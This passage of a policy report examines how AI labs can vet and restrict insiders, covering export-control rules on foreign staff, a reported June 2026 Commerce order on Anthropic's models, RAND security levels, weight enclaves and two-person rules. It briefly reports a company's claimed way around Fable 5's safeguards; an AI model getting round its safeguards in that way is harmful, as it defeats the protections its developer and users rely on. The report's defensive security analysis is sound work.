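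Asking everyone in a sensitive role the same questions is much safer, provided the questions are about conduct and current ties. "Has a foreign government paid you in the past seven years?" is relevant to the job, whereas "Where were your parents born?" mostly reveals ancestry. The lab must also judge answers consistently. It can probably treat a paid post at a Chinese military university as more serious than one at a Canadian hospital, if it would do so regardless of the applicant's origin. Since most people with Chinese ties are of Chinese origin, a rejected applicant could still claim disparate impact, and the lab would need to show why the ties mattered for that role. No American appeals court appears to have ruled on such a policy at a private AI lab.

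A lab can also lawfully refuse a candidate because it can't verify her degree, but a strict deadline for verification could expose it to a discrimination claim. Suppose a lab can confirm 98 of every 100 American degrees in time, but only 70 of every 100 Iranian ones. The Iranian rate is 71 percent of the American rate, and federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 80 percent as evidence of adverse impact. The lab would then have to justify the deadline, which would be hard if the candidate's papers and technical interview had already proved her ability. Allowing more time or accepting other evidence would reduce the legal risk and the number of good researchers the lab lost. If a candidate had forged her degree, the lab could refuse her for dishonesty.

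Export licensing rules give an American lab its strongest legal basis for treating foreign nationals differently. If a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa needs a licence to work with a technology, the lab must deny her access until it has the licence. It cannot extend the restriction to a Chinese citizen with a green card, or to uncontrolled work that merely seems sensitive. The law is unsettled on whether the lab may refuse to hire the H-1B candidate because a licence would take months. Section 1324b does not protect her from citizenship-status discrimination, but she might have a national-origin claim because the licence requirement depends on her nationality.

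In London the same restriction could break British law. The Equality Act has an exception for nationality rules imposed by British legislation, but it would not cover an American licence requirement. The lab would have to persuade a tribunal that the restriction was a proportionate way to protect British national security, or comply with the American rule without sorting its staff by nationality.

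## Access rules based on nationality

American export law sometimes requires a lab to treat its staff differently according to nationality, mainly through the rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. For example, a lab that gives a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer on an H-1B visa in San Francisco has legally exported it to China.

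### How the deemed-export rule works

The rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Suppose the candidate with eight years in China has joined an American lab on an H-1B. Before showing her a technology, the lab has to find out whether it is controlled. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items that gives the reasons each needs a licence and the countries for which it needs one. Published research is exempt.

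Model weights are hard to classify under export rules. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have put the weights of advanced models on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) instead describes this as a policy of not enforcing the rule. BIS can still control an unlisted item by sending a single company an "is informed" letter. Just Security points out that a model's output can also be controlled. For example, an internal model with few safeguards might explain how to make a restricted weapon part.

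The lab must also have released the technology to the researcher for this to count as an export. BIS explained in 2016 that being able to access technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing, and that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release either. If she has permission to open a controlled file but never does, the lab has probably not exported it, though it would need good logs to prove this.

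The rule applies to her while she is on an H-1B but would stop applying the day she received a green card.

Her most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines which country the lab would be exporting to. Her birthplace and the eight years don't affect this. The country would be Singapore if she became a permanent resident while she worked there, and China if she had only a work permit.

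The lab can then look for an exception. Several allow companies to release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but Just Security reports that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. These exceptions depend on the country of destination, and under the deemed-export rule, a release to a Chinese citizen in California counts as a shipment to China. American officials have restricted arms exports to China since 1989 and worry that civilian technology sent there will reach its armed forces. Restrictions based on this worry therefore apply to her regardless of her views on the Chinese army.

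If no exception applies, the lab needs a licence. Each application covers one person and includes her résumé, which officials use to assess the risk of diversion. They can check the résumé, including the eight years the lab could not verify, against intelligence files. Until they decide, the lab must keep her away from the controlled technology, but she can do other work. They may approve the application on condition that the lab follows certain safeguards. Applying for a licence is therefore one of the few ways a private lab can get a government judgement about a named employee, although the judgement covers only the risk of releasing that technology to her.

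### Stricter rules for weapons information

The ITAR, the arms-export rules, are harsher. They treat a release as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, so a release to a Chinese-born engineer who became Canadian still counts as an export to China. The State Department's policy is to deny licences for China, so a lab cannot expect to get one.

This matters to AI labs because they test whether their models can help people build weapons. A lab can't always tell whether an answer falls under the EAR or ITAR until an employee has read it. Just Security suggests that labs may have to exclude some staff from work designed to draw out weapons information, including certain chemical and biological tests, while leaving them general access to the model. This exclusion is fairly narrow and might never affect a Chinese researcher who works on training efficiency.

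### Technology control plans

Companies in aerospace, semiconductors and defence have employed foreign persons under these rules for decades. They use a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may access export-controlled technology and under what safeguards. BIS looks for six elements in a plan. The examples in the right-hand column illustrate what an AI lab might do.

| Element | What it might mean at an AI lab |
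|---|---|
| Management commitment | A named executive can stop a project that would release controlled technology |
| Physical security | Only authorised staff can enter the room where weapons tests take place |
| Information security | The lab logs what staff ask internal models and what the models answer |
| Personnel screening | The lab checks immigration status, restriction lists and, for sensitive work, foreign ties |
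| Training | A team leader knows that a screen-share can be an export |
| Self-evaluation | Someone outside the team tests whether the rules work |

The information-security element needs the most adaptation. An aerospace company can track access to a controlled drawing by logging who opens the file. An AI model can produce controlled information that isn't in any file, so Just Security recommends that labs also log prompts and answers.

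A plan limits how often the lab needs a licence, though it doesn't replace one. If only 12 of a lab's 2,000 staff need controlled technology, and two of the 12 are foreign persons, the lab may have to apply for two licences. A lab that didn't know where its controlled technology was would have to consider whether it needed a licence for each visa holder it employed.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

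Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, as a public version of its more restricted Mythos model, with safeguards against use for hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring an individual licence before it exported Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The requirement explicitly included deemed exports, so it also applied to foreign persons on Anthropic's own staff.

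Nothing in the published accounts suggests that officials suspected those employees. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report that Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was another company's claim that it had found a way around the safeguards. Axios later identified the company as Amazon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

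Two anonymous sources, both with a stake in the story, gave conflicting accounts of what happened before the letter. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. An administration official said the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

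Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign persons, so it switched both models off for all customers. It could identify the foreign persons among its employees much more easily, since any employer has to check a new hire's permission to work. Those employees could no longer lawfully use models that some of them had presumably helped to build. The order applied to every country, so a British engineer on a work visa was in the same position as a Chinese one.

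Talks began almost at once, with Anthropic's technical staff meeting Commerce Department officials and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on June 15. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also one of the main negotiators, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

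Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign national employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign national employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The controls on Fable 5 remained. Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for future releases, but neither side explained how it had dealt with the original complaint.

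Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the rest of the controls, including those on deemed exports, on June 30. The licence requirement had therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign staff for 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require such a review. A lab therefore can't count on any warning before the next order.

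### Were permanent residents covered?

Anthropic and the press described the order's scope differently. Anthropic wrote that it applied to "any foreign national", a phrase that normally includes green card holders. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered the company's "non-citizen employees". *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that it limited access to "US nationals". Under all three descriptions, a Chinese citizen with a green card would have lost access.

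The order almost certainly did not cover permanent residents, because Lutnick used "foreign person" and "deemed export", both terms from the EAR. The remaining doubt comes from his second letter, which refers to "foreign national employees". This was probably loose drafting, since he was lifting a restriction and had no reason to widen it.

A manager who relied on the news reports and cut off access for staff with green cards would have gone further than the government's order required, and might have broken the law against citizenship discrimination.

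### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to issue the order. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives answers but never gets the weights. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the bureau lacked it. Lutnick had also restricted people from all countries by relying on a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia.

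Harvard Law Review finds unconvincing one reply Commerce could have made, that access leaks the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make handing over object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable one. Rozenshtein (2026), however, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the government's legal authority plausible, though he found the facts murky.

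Most of these doubts concern customers. An engineer who can copy the weights receives the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review accepts that this is probably a release. An order limited to staff who handle the weights would therefore be much harder to challenge than the one Anthropic received, although a court might still object to a ban on every nationality.

### The senators' questions and the idea of a wider ban

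Six weeks before the order, two Republican senators had asked the labs directly about their Chinese staff. Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote on April 29 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They asked how many nationals of the People's Republic of China (PRC) each company employed, how many of them could reach the weights, and which roles were "so sensitive that PRC nationals are not permitted to hold them". They wanted answers by May 26, according to the text in Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). (Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gives the deadline as May 20.)

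A company asked which roles are closed to certain nationalities may look careless if it answers "none". But if it lists roles that no law or licence requirement forces it to close, it gives rejected Chinese applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. The safest truthful answer would describe the roles that need an export licence and explain what happens when someone lacks one.

The senators' evidence also fits their questions poorly. They cited a report that Chinese intelligence targets ethnic Chinese people abroad and that those with family or money in China are especially vulnerable to pressure. Many of these people are American citizens, whom a count of PRC nationals would miss. They also cited Linwei Ding's conviction and wrote that Chinese national policy had motivated him. Four months later, the judge threw out the espionage counts.

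In their letter, they asked about restrictions but did not propose any. Trump administration officials had suggested a bar on foreign staff, which would have gone further, but the president left it out of his June 2 executive order. That order led to a government framework for the most advanced models, which the administration had not published by October 13 (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Researchers on visas therefore could not check whether it affected them.

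### The ban at the national laboratories

The US Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories, which work on subjects from nuclear weapons to AI. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025) records a hearing that February in which politicians and former officials argued about nationality rules. A ban on nationals of adversary countries already covered the three nuclear weapons laboratories, and the senators were debating whether to extend it to the other 14.

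The model for an extension was section 436 of the previous year's intelligence bill, which would have barred nationals of adversary countries from the laboratories unless the Secretary of Energy decided that the benefit to national or economic security outweighed the risk. The Senate Intelligence Committee had approved it 17–0, but it was left out of the final defence bill. Senator Tom Cotton, who promised to bring it back, listed China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. He said he did not mean naturalised citizens or permanent residents.

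Cotton's main figure was that about 8,000 of the laboratories' 40,000 foreign visitors in a year were Chinese or Russian, while Chinese and Russian laboratories admitted practically no Americans. This shows an unequal exchange, but it doesn't show how many of the 8,000 took anything they shouldn't have.

Paul Dabbar, who had overseen the laboratories as an under secretary in Trump's first term, made a better argument, that officials had delegated approvals so far down that a Chinese employee might be able to recommend visitors from China. Cotton added that a scientist rejected by one laboratory could apply to another. Dabbar wanted to reverse the default and bar visitors from China unless a senior official granted a waiver, which would at least make someone answerable for each decision.

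Geraldine Richmond, an under secretary under President Biden, preferred to judge the project and the person. The department had a matrix that rated technologies by risk and set controls for each, and she thought scientists should stay free to work together on research they were going to publish anyway. When a laboratory's managers and intelligence officers disagreed about a visitor, the case went to her, but she said she never received a concerning one. This contradicts Dabbar less than it seems to, because if officials lower down were approving people too easily, they would have had few disagreements to send up.

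Richmond also told the senators that she had received a letter offering her $40,000 for an hour's work, which she took as an attempt to recruit her. A ban on foreign nationals would not prevent such offers to Americans. Senator Martin Heinrich said the department's recent layoffs had left people with clearances short of money and easier to recruit.

Heinrich also reminded the committee that two immigrants from wartime enemy countries, Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, had helped build the atomic bomb. A ban on foreign nationals would have excluded Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when his team ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942. It would not have affected Bethe, who had naturalised the year before. Cotton's exemption for permanent residents would probably have covered Fermi.

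Anna Puglisi, a former counterintelligence officer, took a position between the two. She wanted much closer attention to researchers' ties to the Chinese state, but warned that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would only benefit China.

A waiver system makes more sense at a government laboratory than at a private lab. The Energy Department has its own intelligence office and counterintelligence officers on site, so whoever decides on a waiver can get information about the person. A company that adopted the same ban without a law requiring it would not have that information, and would probably be discriminating unlawfully.

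### Who a nationality rule catches

A nationality rule has advantages. A lab can apply it in minutes, while a proper review of a researcher's foreign ties takes weeks and depends partly on the researcher's honesty. Neither a persuasive liar nor a prejudiced assessor can sway the decision. The rule might also protect Chinese staff, since officials in Beijing would have less reason to threaten a researcher's parents if they knew that no Chinese citizen could access the model weights.

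Supporters of access rules based on nationality rely most on Chinese law. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and several speakers at the hearing argued that no Chinese citizen can safely refuse. Citizenship is a fairly good guide to who has this duty, because China does not recognise dual nationality and its citizens normally lose Chinese citizenship when they naturalise in America.

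But a legal duty is hard to enforce against someone in California. Chinese officials would have to threaten the person's relatives or property in China, or wait for the person to visit. They could do the same to a former citizen, and the fact that naturalisation had ended the legal duty would hardly deter them.

The usual American rules don't cover everyone who has the duty, because they exempt permanent residents, including those who are still Chinese citizens. The table compares three possible bans on access to the weights. Its two columns on listed countries use Cotton's list.

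| Person | All foreign persons | Citizens of listed countries, except permanent residents | All citizens of listed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate, on an H-1B | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| The candidate, with a green card | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| The candidate, after naturalising | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| British engineer on an H-1B | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Linwei Ding at his first theft in 2022 | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
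| Abdulrahman Alfozan, who denies the charge against him | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| American-born citizen with the same eight years in China | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A ban on foreign persons would have stopped none of the three real people in the table at the time of the alleged or proven acts. It would have restricted Ding when Google hired him in 2019, but it would have stopped applying to him in 2021, a year before he began stealing. Only the widest ban would have stopped Ding, and Alfozan's country is not on the list. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, particularly as none of the three people took model weights, but they don't support the narrower bans.

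Suppose that ten of the engineers who can copy a lab's weights grew up in China and have parents there. Three are on H-1Bs, four have green cards and three are naturalised. A ban on foreign persons would remove only the three on H-1Bs, and a ban on Chinese citizens would also remove the four with green cards. The lab would still have to decide what to do about the remaining engineers, whose parents are just as exposed, and if it had a good way of doing that, it could use it for all ten.

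A nationality rule is easier to defend as a short emergency measure. If the government learned that Chinese officials were pressuring staff at a particular lab, it could reasonably bar every Chinese citizen there, including green card holders, from accessing the model weights for a few weeks while it reviewed them one by one.

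## Limiting access when a history cannot be verified

A lab that can't confirm a researcher's past can still limit how much any one person could steal. It can use compartmentalized access, dividing work so that each person can reach only what their job requires. This protects the lab in the same way against a planted insider, an employee who is recruited after being hired, and an American engineer who wants to take files to a rival. The lab therefore depends less on correctly judging who is honest.

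A lab gives staff access only to the code and documents of the projects they work on. Staff can use a model without being able to copy its weights. Two people must approve dangerous operations, the equipment limits how much data can leave, and the lab logs who did what. New staff start with little access and get more after reviews. Technology control plans already do much of this for export-controlled files.

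### Using a model without copying it

Most researchers need only a model's answers, not the file that holds its weights. A lab can keep the weights on locked-down machines and let staff query the model much as customers do. Nevo wants labs to harden every route to the weights against copying, including those that insiders use. He suggests limiting how much data can pass through these routes, and using air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, for researchers who need freer access.

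The SL5 Standard develops this idea into the *weight enclave*, an isolated group of machines that holds the weights of the most capable models. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, training, fine-tuning and any other work that touches the weights directly happens inside an enclave. Engineers can't log in and experiment there. They write code outside, the lab tests and cryptographically signs it, and the enclave runs only signed code. Moving the weights takes two authorised people, at least one of them a custodian from the highest vetting tier.

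Hardware also caps the rate at which data can leave the enclave. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 100 kilobytes per second. An insider who used all of that capacity continuously would need about 230 days to extract the weights, and colleagues would notice long before then that their own results were not coming through.

The cap works only if the model is much larger than the results researchers need to take out, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. A lab that sells its model to millions of customers sends out enormous quantities of text, so it can't put such a tight cap on the machines that serve those customers. An insider might also combine several approved operations into one that leaks data, and current chips have no mechanism to prevent this, according to the draft. Nor would the cap stop someone from sending out notes on how the lab trained the model, since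 a page of them would pass through the connection in a fraction of a second.

The enclave is still a design. According to a profile published by MATS, an AI safety research programme, the SL5 team is prototyping mock data centres with frontier labs and hopes to have worked out the technical path by 2028.

### Dividing up ideas

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for protecting model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended the levels to the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are harder to protect because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A lab may choose different levels for the two, such as Level 4 for its weights and Level 2 for its techniques and know-how.

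| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | How the lab divides up ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with up to $1,000 | No compartments; any employee can read any project |
| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups with up to $1 million, and the lab's own insiders | Named compartments with access lists; software enforces them and logs transfers |
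| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading states, with about 100 people and $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people needed to open the most sensitive material |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, with up to $1 billion | Separate buildings; nobody works in two of the top compartments |

RAND illustrates the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how another team's secret training recipe performs with different kinds of data. At Level 1, she opens that team's files and reads the whole recipe. At Level 2, her manager asks the team's leader, who sends a summary that answers her question but leaves out the recipe.

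At Level 3, someone inside the recipe's compartment writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel, and the system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At Level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At Level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrator, and two people hand over the answer on a removable drive.

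Level 3 covers insiders such as a disgruntled employee, but a government-backed spy is harder to defend against. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the separate keys of Level 4 the main structural defence against a planted employee, because they would limit him to one area of the lab's knowledge. They add that he would still be hard to detect.

The levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts whom RAND consulted around a workshop in May 2025, and nobody has tested the levels against real spies. The experts largely agreed about Levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about whether the benefits of the stricter measures outweigh their drawbacks.

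### Fewer people, and two at a time

One of the first steps RAND recommends to labs is to reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights. Simple arithmetic shows how much this could help. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each employee has a 0.1 percent chance of being an insider, independently of everyone else. If *n* people can each copy the weights alone, the chance that at least one of them is an insider is

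1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is 63 percent for 1,000 people and 4.9 percent for 50. If copying takes two people, a thief needs an accomplice with access, so the relevant figure is the chance that the group includes at least two insiders.

| People with access | At least one insider | At least two insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |

A two-person rule helps much less in a large group, where there is a 26 percent chance of two insiders. Combining the rule with a small group reduces the risk from 63 percent to 0.12 percent, without the lab learning anything new about anyone's past.

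But insiders are probably not independent. A spy who learns that he needs a second approval can try to recruit a colleague or get a friend hired. If a lone insider succeeds at this 10 percent of the time, the chance of two insiders among the 50 rises from 0.12 percent to about 0.6 percent.

A careless approver can help someone seeking improper access as much as a corrupt one can. If approvers pass one request in ten without reading it, that person's first attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and a much better chance if he knows which colleague never reads requests. A lab should therefore assign the second approver automatically. If the choice is random among the other 49 people in a group of 50, two conspirators have only about a 2 percent chance of being paired on any one request. The federal guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce also suggests rotating these duties to make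 collusion harder.

Insiders may also cluster because a foreign service has targeted a particular team. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a team of 50 has been targeted, that each member of a targeted team has a 10 percent chance of being an insider, and that other teams have no insiders. The average risk per person is still 0.1 percent. The chance of at least one insider falls from 4.9 percent to about 1 percent, but the chance of at least two rises from 0.12 percent to almost 1 percent. A two-person rule is then nearly useless, because a team with one insider almost certainly has several. Nobody knows how much real insiders cluster, so 0.12 percent is best treated as the most favourable case.

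### Los Alamos

The laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs vetted its staff and restricted their access to information, but Soviet spies got past both measures. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what the job required. Many workers at the uranium plants in Tennessee did not know what they were making. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, persuaded Groves to let the cleared scientists there talk freely among themselves, including at a weekly colloquium. The army compensated by isolating the site, censoring mail and restricting travel.

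Many of the leading scientists at Los Alamos came from Europe, including Fermi and Bethe. So did Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union when he became a British citizen in 1942. He came to America the following year with a group of British scientists and reached Los Alamos in August 1944.

Fuchs's history was unverifiable in almost the modern sense, because his early records were in Nazi Germany. In 1934 a German consul told the British police that he was a communist. This was correct, but MI5 gave it little weight, partly because the information came from the Gestapo, which called many of its opponents communists. American officials then accepted Britain's assurance about him without investigating him themselves.

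Compartmentalization at first limited what Klaus Fuchs could give away. While he worked in New York on the theory of separating uranium, he apparently did not know where the production plant was. At Los Alamos he worked on the plutonium bomb and heard the general discussions, and in June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb. He confessed in 1950, after American codebreakers had read Soviet messages that pointed to him, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

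Two other Los Alamos spies came from New York. David Greenglass, an army machinist, later pleaded guilty. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, was never charged, though late in life he all but admitted helping the Soviets. Greenglass saw mainly what came through his workshop, and his crude sketches were worth far less than Fuchs's report. This is decent evidence that restricting access reduces the damage, whoever the spy is.

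It is harder to judge whether stricter compartments would have been better overall, because no one can know how long they would have delayed the work. In the summer of 1944 the scientists found that their simpler plutonium design would not work, and the laboratory reorganised itself around another one within weeks. Open discussion probably helped them do this, but it also gave Fuchs much of the information he passed on.

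### What the labs do

OpenAI limited access to sensitive projects through a system of compartments called "tenting". During development of its o1 model in 2024, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office spaces, according to *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, McKay's summary of the Financial Times' 2025 report. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing", and the company later refined the system. By July 2025, it also kept some technology on offline computers and blocked outgoing connections unless someone had approved them.

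Former employees describe much looser access elsewhere in the company. In November 2026 The Indian Express carried a Reuters report that most of OpenAI's code was in a single repository, according to five people familiar with the company's practices. Anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity once gave some protection, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

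OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can restrict access to a few projects and leave the rest open. Outsiders can't tell how much valuable work is still in the open part.

Wide access also helps outside attackers, because anyone who takes over an employee's account can read whatever that employee can. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI said it had acted to reduce the risk of similar attacks. One of Reuters' sources said that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

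When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, in May 2025, it said that access to its model weights required authorisation from two people and that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding them. But the standard did not cover insiders who already had access to those systems or could request it, who are the main subject of this section. A separate Anthropic white paper on running models inside isolated hardware lists restricted access for operators among the guarantees a provider should give.

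Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels in its published safety framework. Nevo criticised the company for planning only Level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, since that level isn't designed to stop insiders. The framework recommended higher levels for models that could speed up AI research. Nevo was harsher about OpenAI, writing that its framework didn't commit it to any concrete security measures for comparable dangers.

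None of the three companies appears to publish how many employees can copy its weights. Publishing that number would make the calculation above much more useful, but it could also help a foreign intelligence service.

### What compartments cost

Compartments protect files much better than ideas, because a researcher who can't download a colleague's notes can still remember what he said at lunch. The experts RAND consulted put human spying at the top of their concerns, and they included cases where staff unintentionally give something away at a conference or a party.

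Researchers also need to know what is happening outside their own project. An engineer whose training run keeps failing may not know that another team has already solved the same problem, and she can't request a document she doesn't know exists. A lab can reduce duplicated work by publishing short internal summaries. It can also appoint a few people who see several projects and can put teams in touch, though those people then become the best targets for a spy.

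System administrators pose a similar problem, because someone has to be able to repair the system that enforces the limits. Edward Snowden, who took a huge number of secret files from the US National Security Agency in 2013, was a cleared contractor who had worked as a systems administrator. The agency then introduced a two-person rule for administrators. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that, from Level 3, administrators get extra powers only for a particular task and a short time. At Level 4, the operating system would stop even a privileged user in one compartment from reading files in another.

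AI tools can undo the separation by accident. A coding assistant that can read every project may answer a question using documents the person asking is not allowed to open. Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to look up OpenAI's Saudi meetings. An assistant should therefore have no more access than the person using it, though this limit makes it less useful.

Limiting access takes up staff time. If compartments take two hours of a 40-hour week from each of 1,000 researchers, again an assumed figure, the lab loses the work of 50 people. If only the 50 people who handle the weights lose that time, it loses the work of two or three. Strict limits on the weights are therefore a much easier choice than strict limits on all research. Will DePue wrote after leaving his research job at OpenAI that AI leaders in such a tense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". At Level 5, staff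 might even have to live on site, which few researchers would probably accept if a rival lab didn't require it.

### Limits by role and limits by origin

Assigning access by role is normal practice, and RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends it even for ordinary AI systems. A lab could save time by limiting access only for staff from certain countries. But a two-person rule for everyone who handles the weights applies equally to a colleague from Ohio and one from Wuhan, so neither has reason to take it as an accusation.

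If only the colleague from Wuhan needs a second approval, she has to ask permission for things the rest of her team can do freely. She will miss meetings, take longer to finish the same work and probably wait longer for promotion. Her colleagues will also learn that the company considers people like her suspect. Such a rule may create a lower class of employee, and it exposes the company to a discrimination claim.

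Removing people from distrusted countries is also weaker security, under most assumptions, than a two-person rule for everyone. Suppose 15 of the 50 people who can copy the weights come from countries the lab distrusts. If the lab removes those 15 and lets the other 35 act alone, the chance of an insider among the 35 is 3.4 percent. If it keeps all 50 under a two-person rule, the chance of two insiders among them is 0.12 percent.

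The two-person rule still does better if the 15 really are more dangerous. If each of them has a 1 percent chance of being an insider, 20 times the 0.05 percent chance for each of the others, removing them leaves a risk of 1.7 percent, while the two-person rule leaves 1.2 percent. These figures assume that each person's chance of being an insider is independent of the others'. If one government had recruited several of the 15 together, removing them could be the better defence, though a lab with evidence of that would do better to investigate them.

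RAND's highest level does take nationality into account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would restrict some insights to staff cleared by a single country and would not routinely share them with foreign nationals. A private lab probably couldn't do this without government help. The restriction is also a reason to keep the top compartments as small as possible, since moving a project into them shuts out most of the lab's foreign researchers.

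### One new hire's first year

Suppose the candidate with eight years in China joins the American lab in February 2027. The lab has confirmed her degree and most of her jobs, but it still hasn't confirmed what she did in 2022. It puts her on a team that selects training data, where her work needs no export licence. An American-born engineer who joins the same team that week gets the same access.

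For the first three months, she can read her own team's code and documents and send questions to an unreleased model. She can't search other projects or access model weights. In April she needs to know how one training method handles Chinese text, and the team responsible for it sends her a two-page summary.

At her first review, in May, her manager looks at her work and any unusual log entries. He also asks her, as he asks everyone, about outside jobs and approaches from strangers. The lab has also found a former colleague who confirms that she worked on an advertising system for part of 2022. She may now send code to the enclave, where it runs after another engineer reviews it and the lab signs it.

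In August she wants to study the model's internal signals, but the files are too large to take out under the data cap. She rewrites her program to run the analysis inside the enclave and export only the charts, which takes her nine days. In November a training run fails overnight, and she gets administrator rights that expire automatically after four hours so she can help repair it alongside a colleague.

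By February 2028 she has done nothing suspicious, but a patient spy wouldn't have either. If 98 of every 100 honest employees and 95 of every 100 planted ones would get through the year without raising concern, her clean record lowers the odds that she is a plant by only about 3 percent. The lab has mainly learned that she is good at her job and what access the job requires.

A position then opens on the team of 50 that looks after the model's weights. The lab still can't verify what she did for part of 2022, and her parents still live in Wuhan. It asks her about both, as it would ask anyone with a similar history, and offers her the position on the same terms as everyone else on the team. Even if she is a spy, she can't copy the weights without an accomplice, a careless colleague or a flaw in the system.

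## The China Initiative and its errors

From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative to catch people stealing technology for China. Prosecutors convicted some of them, but they also charged professors whose cases collapsed once someone checked what an unreported tie to China meant. Investigators misread contracts, grant forms and scientific emails even though they had search warrants and intelligence files. A lab's security team has to interpret the same kinds of evidence but can't get warrants or intelligence files.

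### What the department set out to do

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on November 1, 2018. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Session’s China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018) describes it as part of a broader response to Chinese national security threats, following a government investigation of China's trade practices. In its summary, *The DOJ’s New China Initiative Places Chinese Companies at Risk* (2018), the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed expected enforcement to concentrate on trade secrets, foreign corruption, controlled technology, hacking and covert influence campaigns. One of the initiative's ten goals concerned "non-traditional collectors", the department's term for researchers in universities, laboratories and defence companies who have been drawn into passing on technology.

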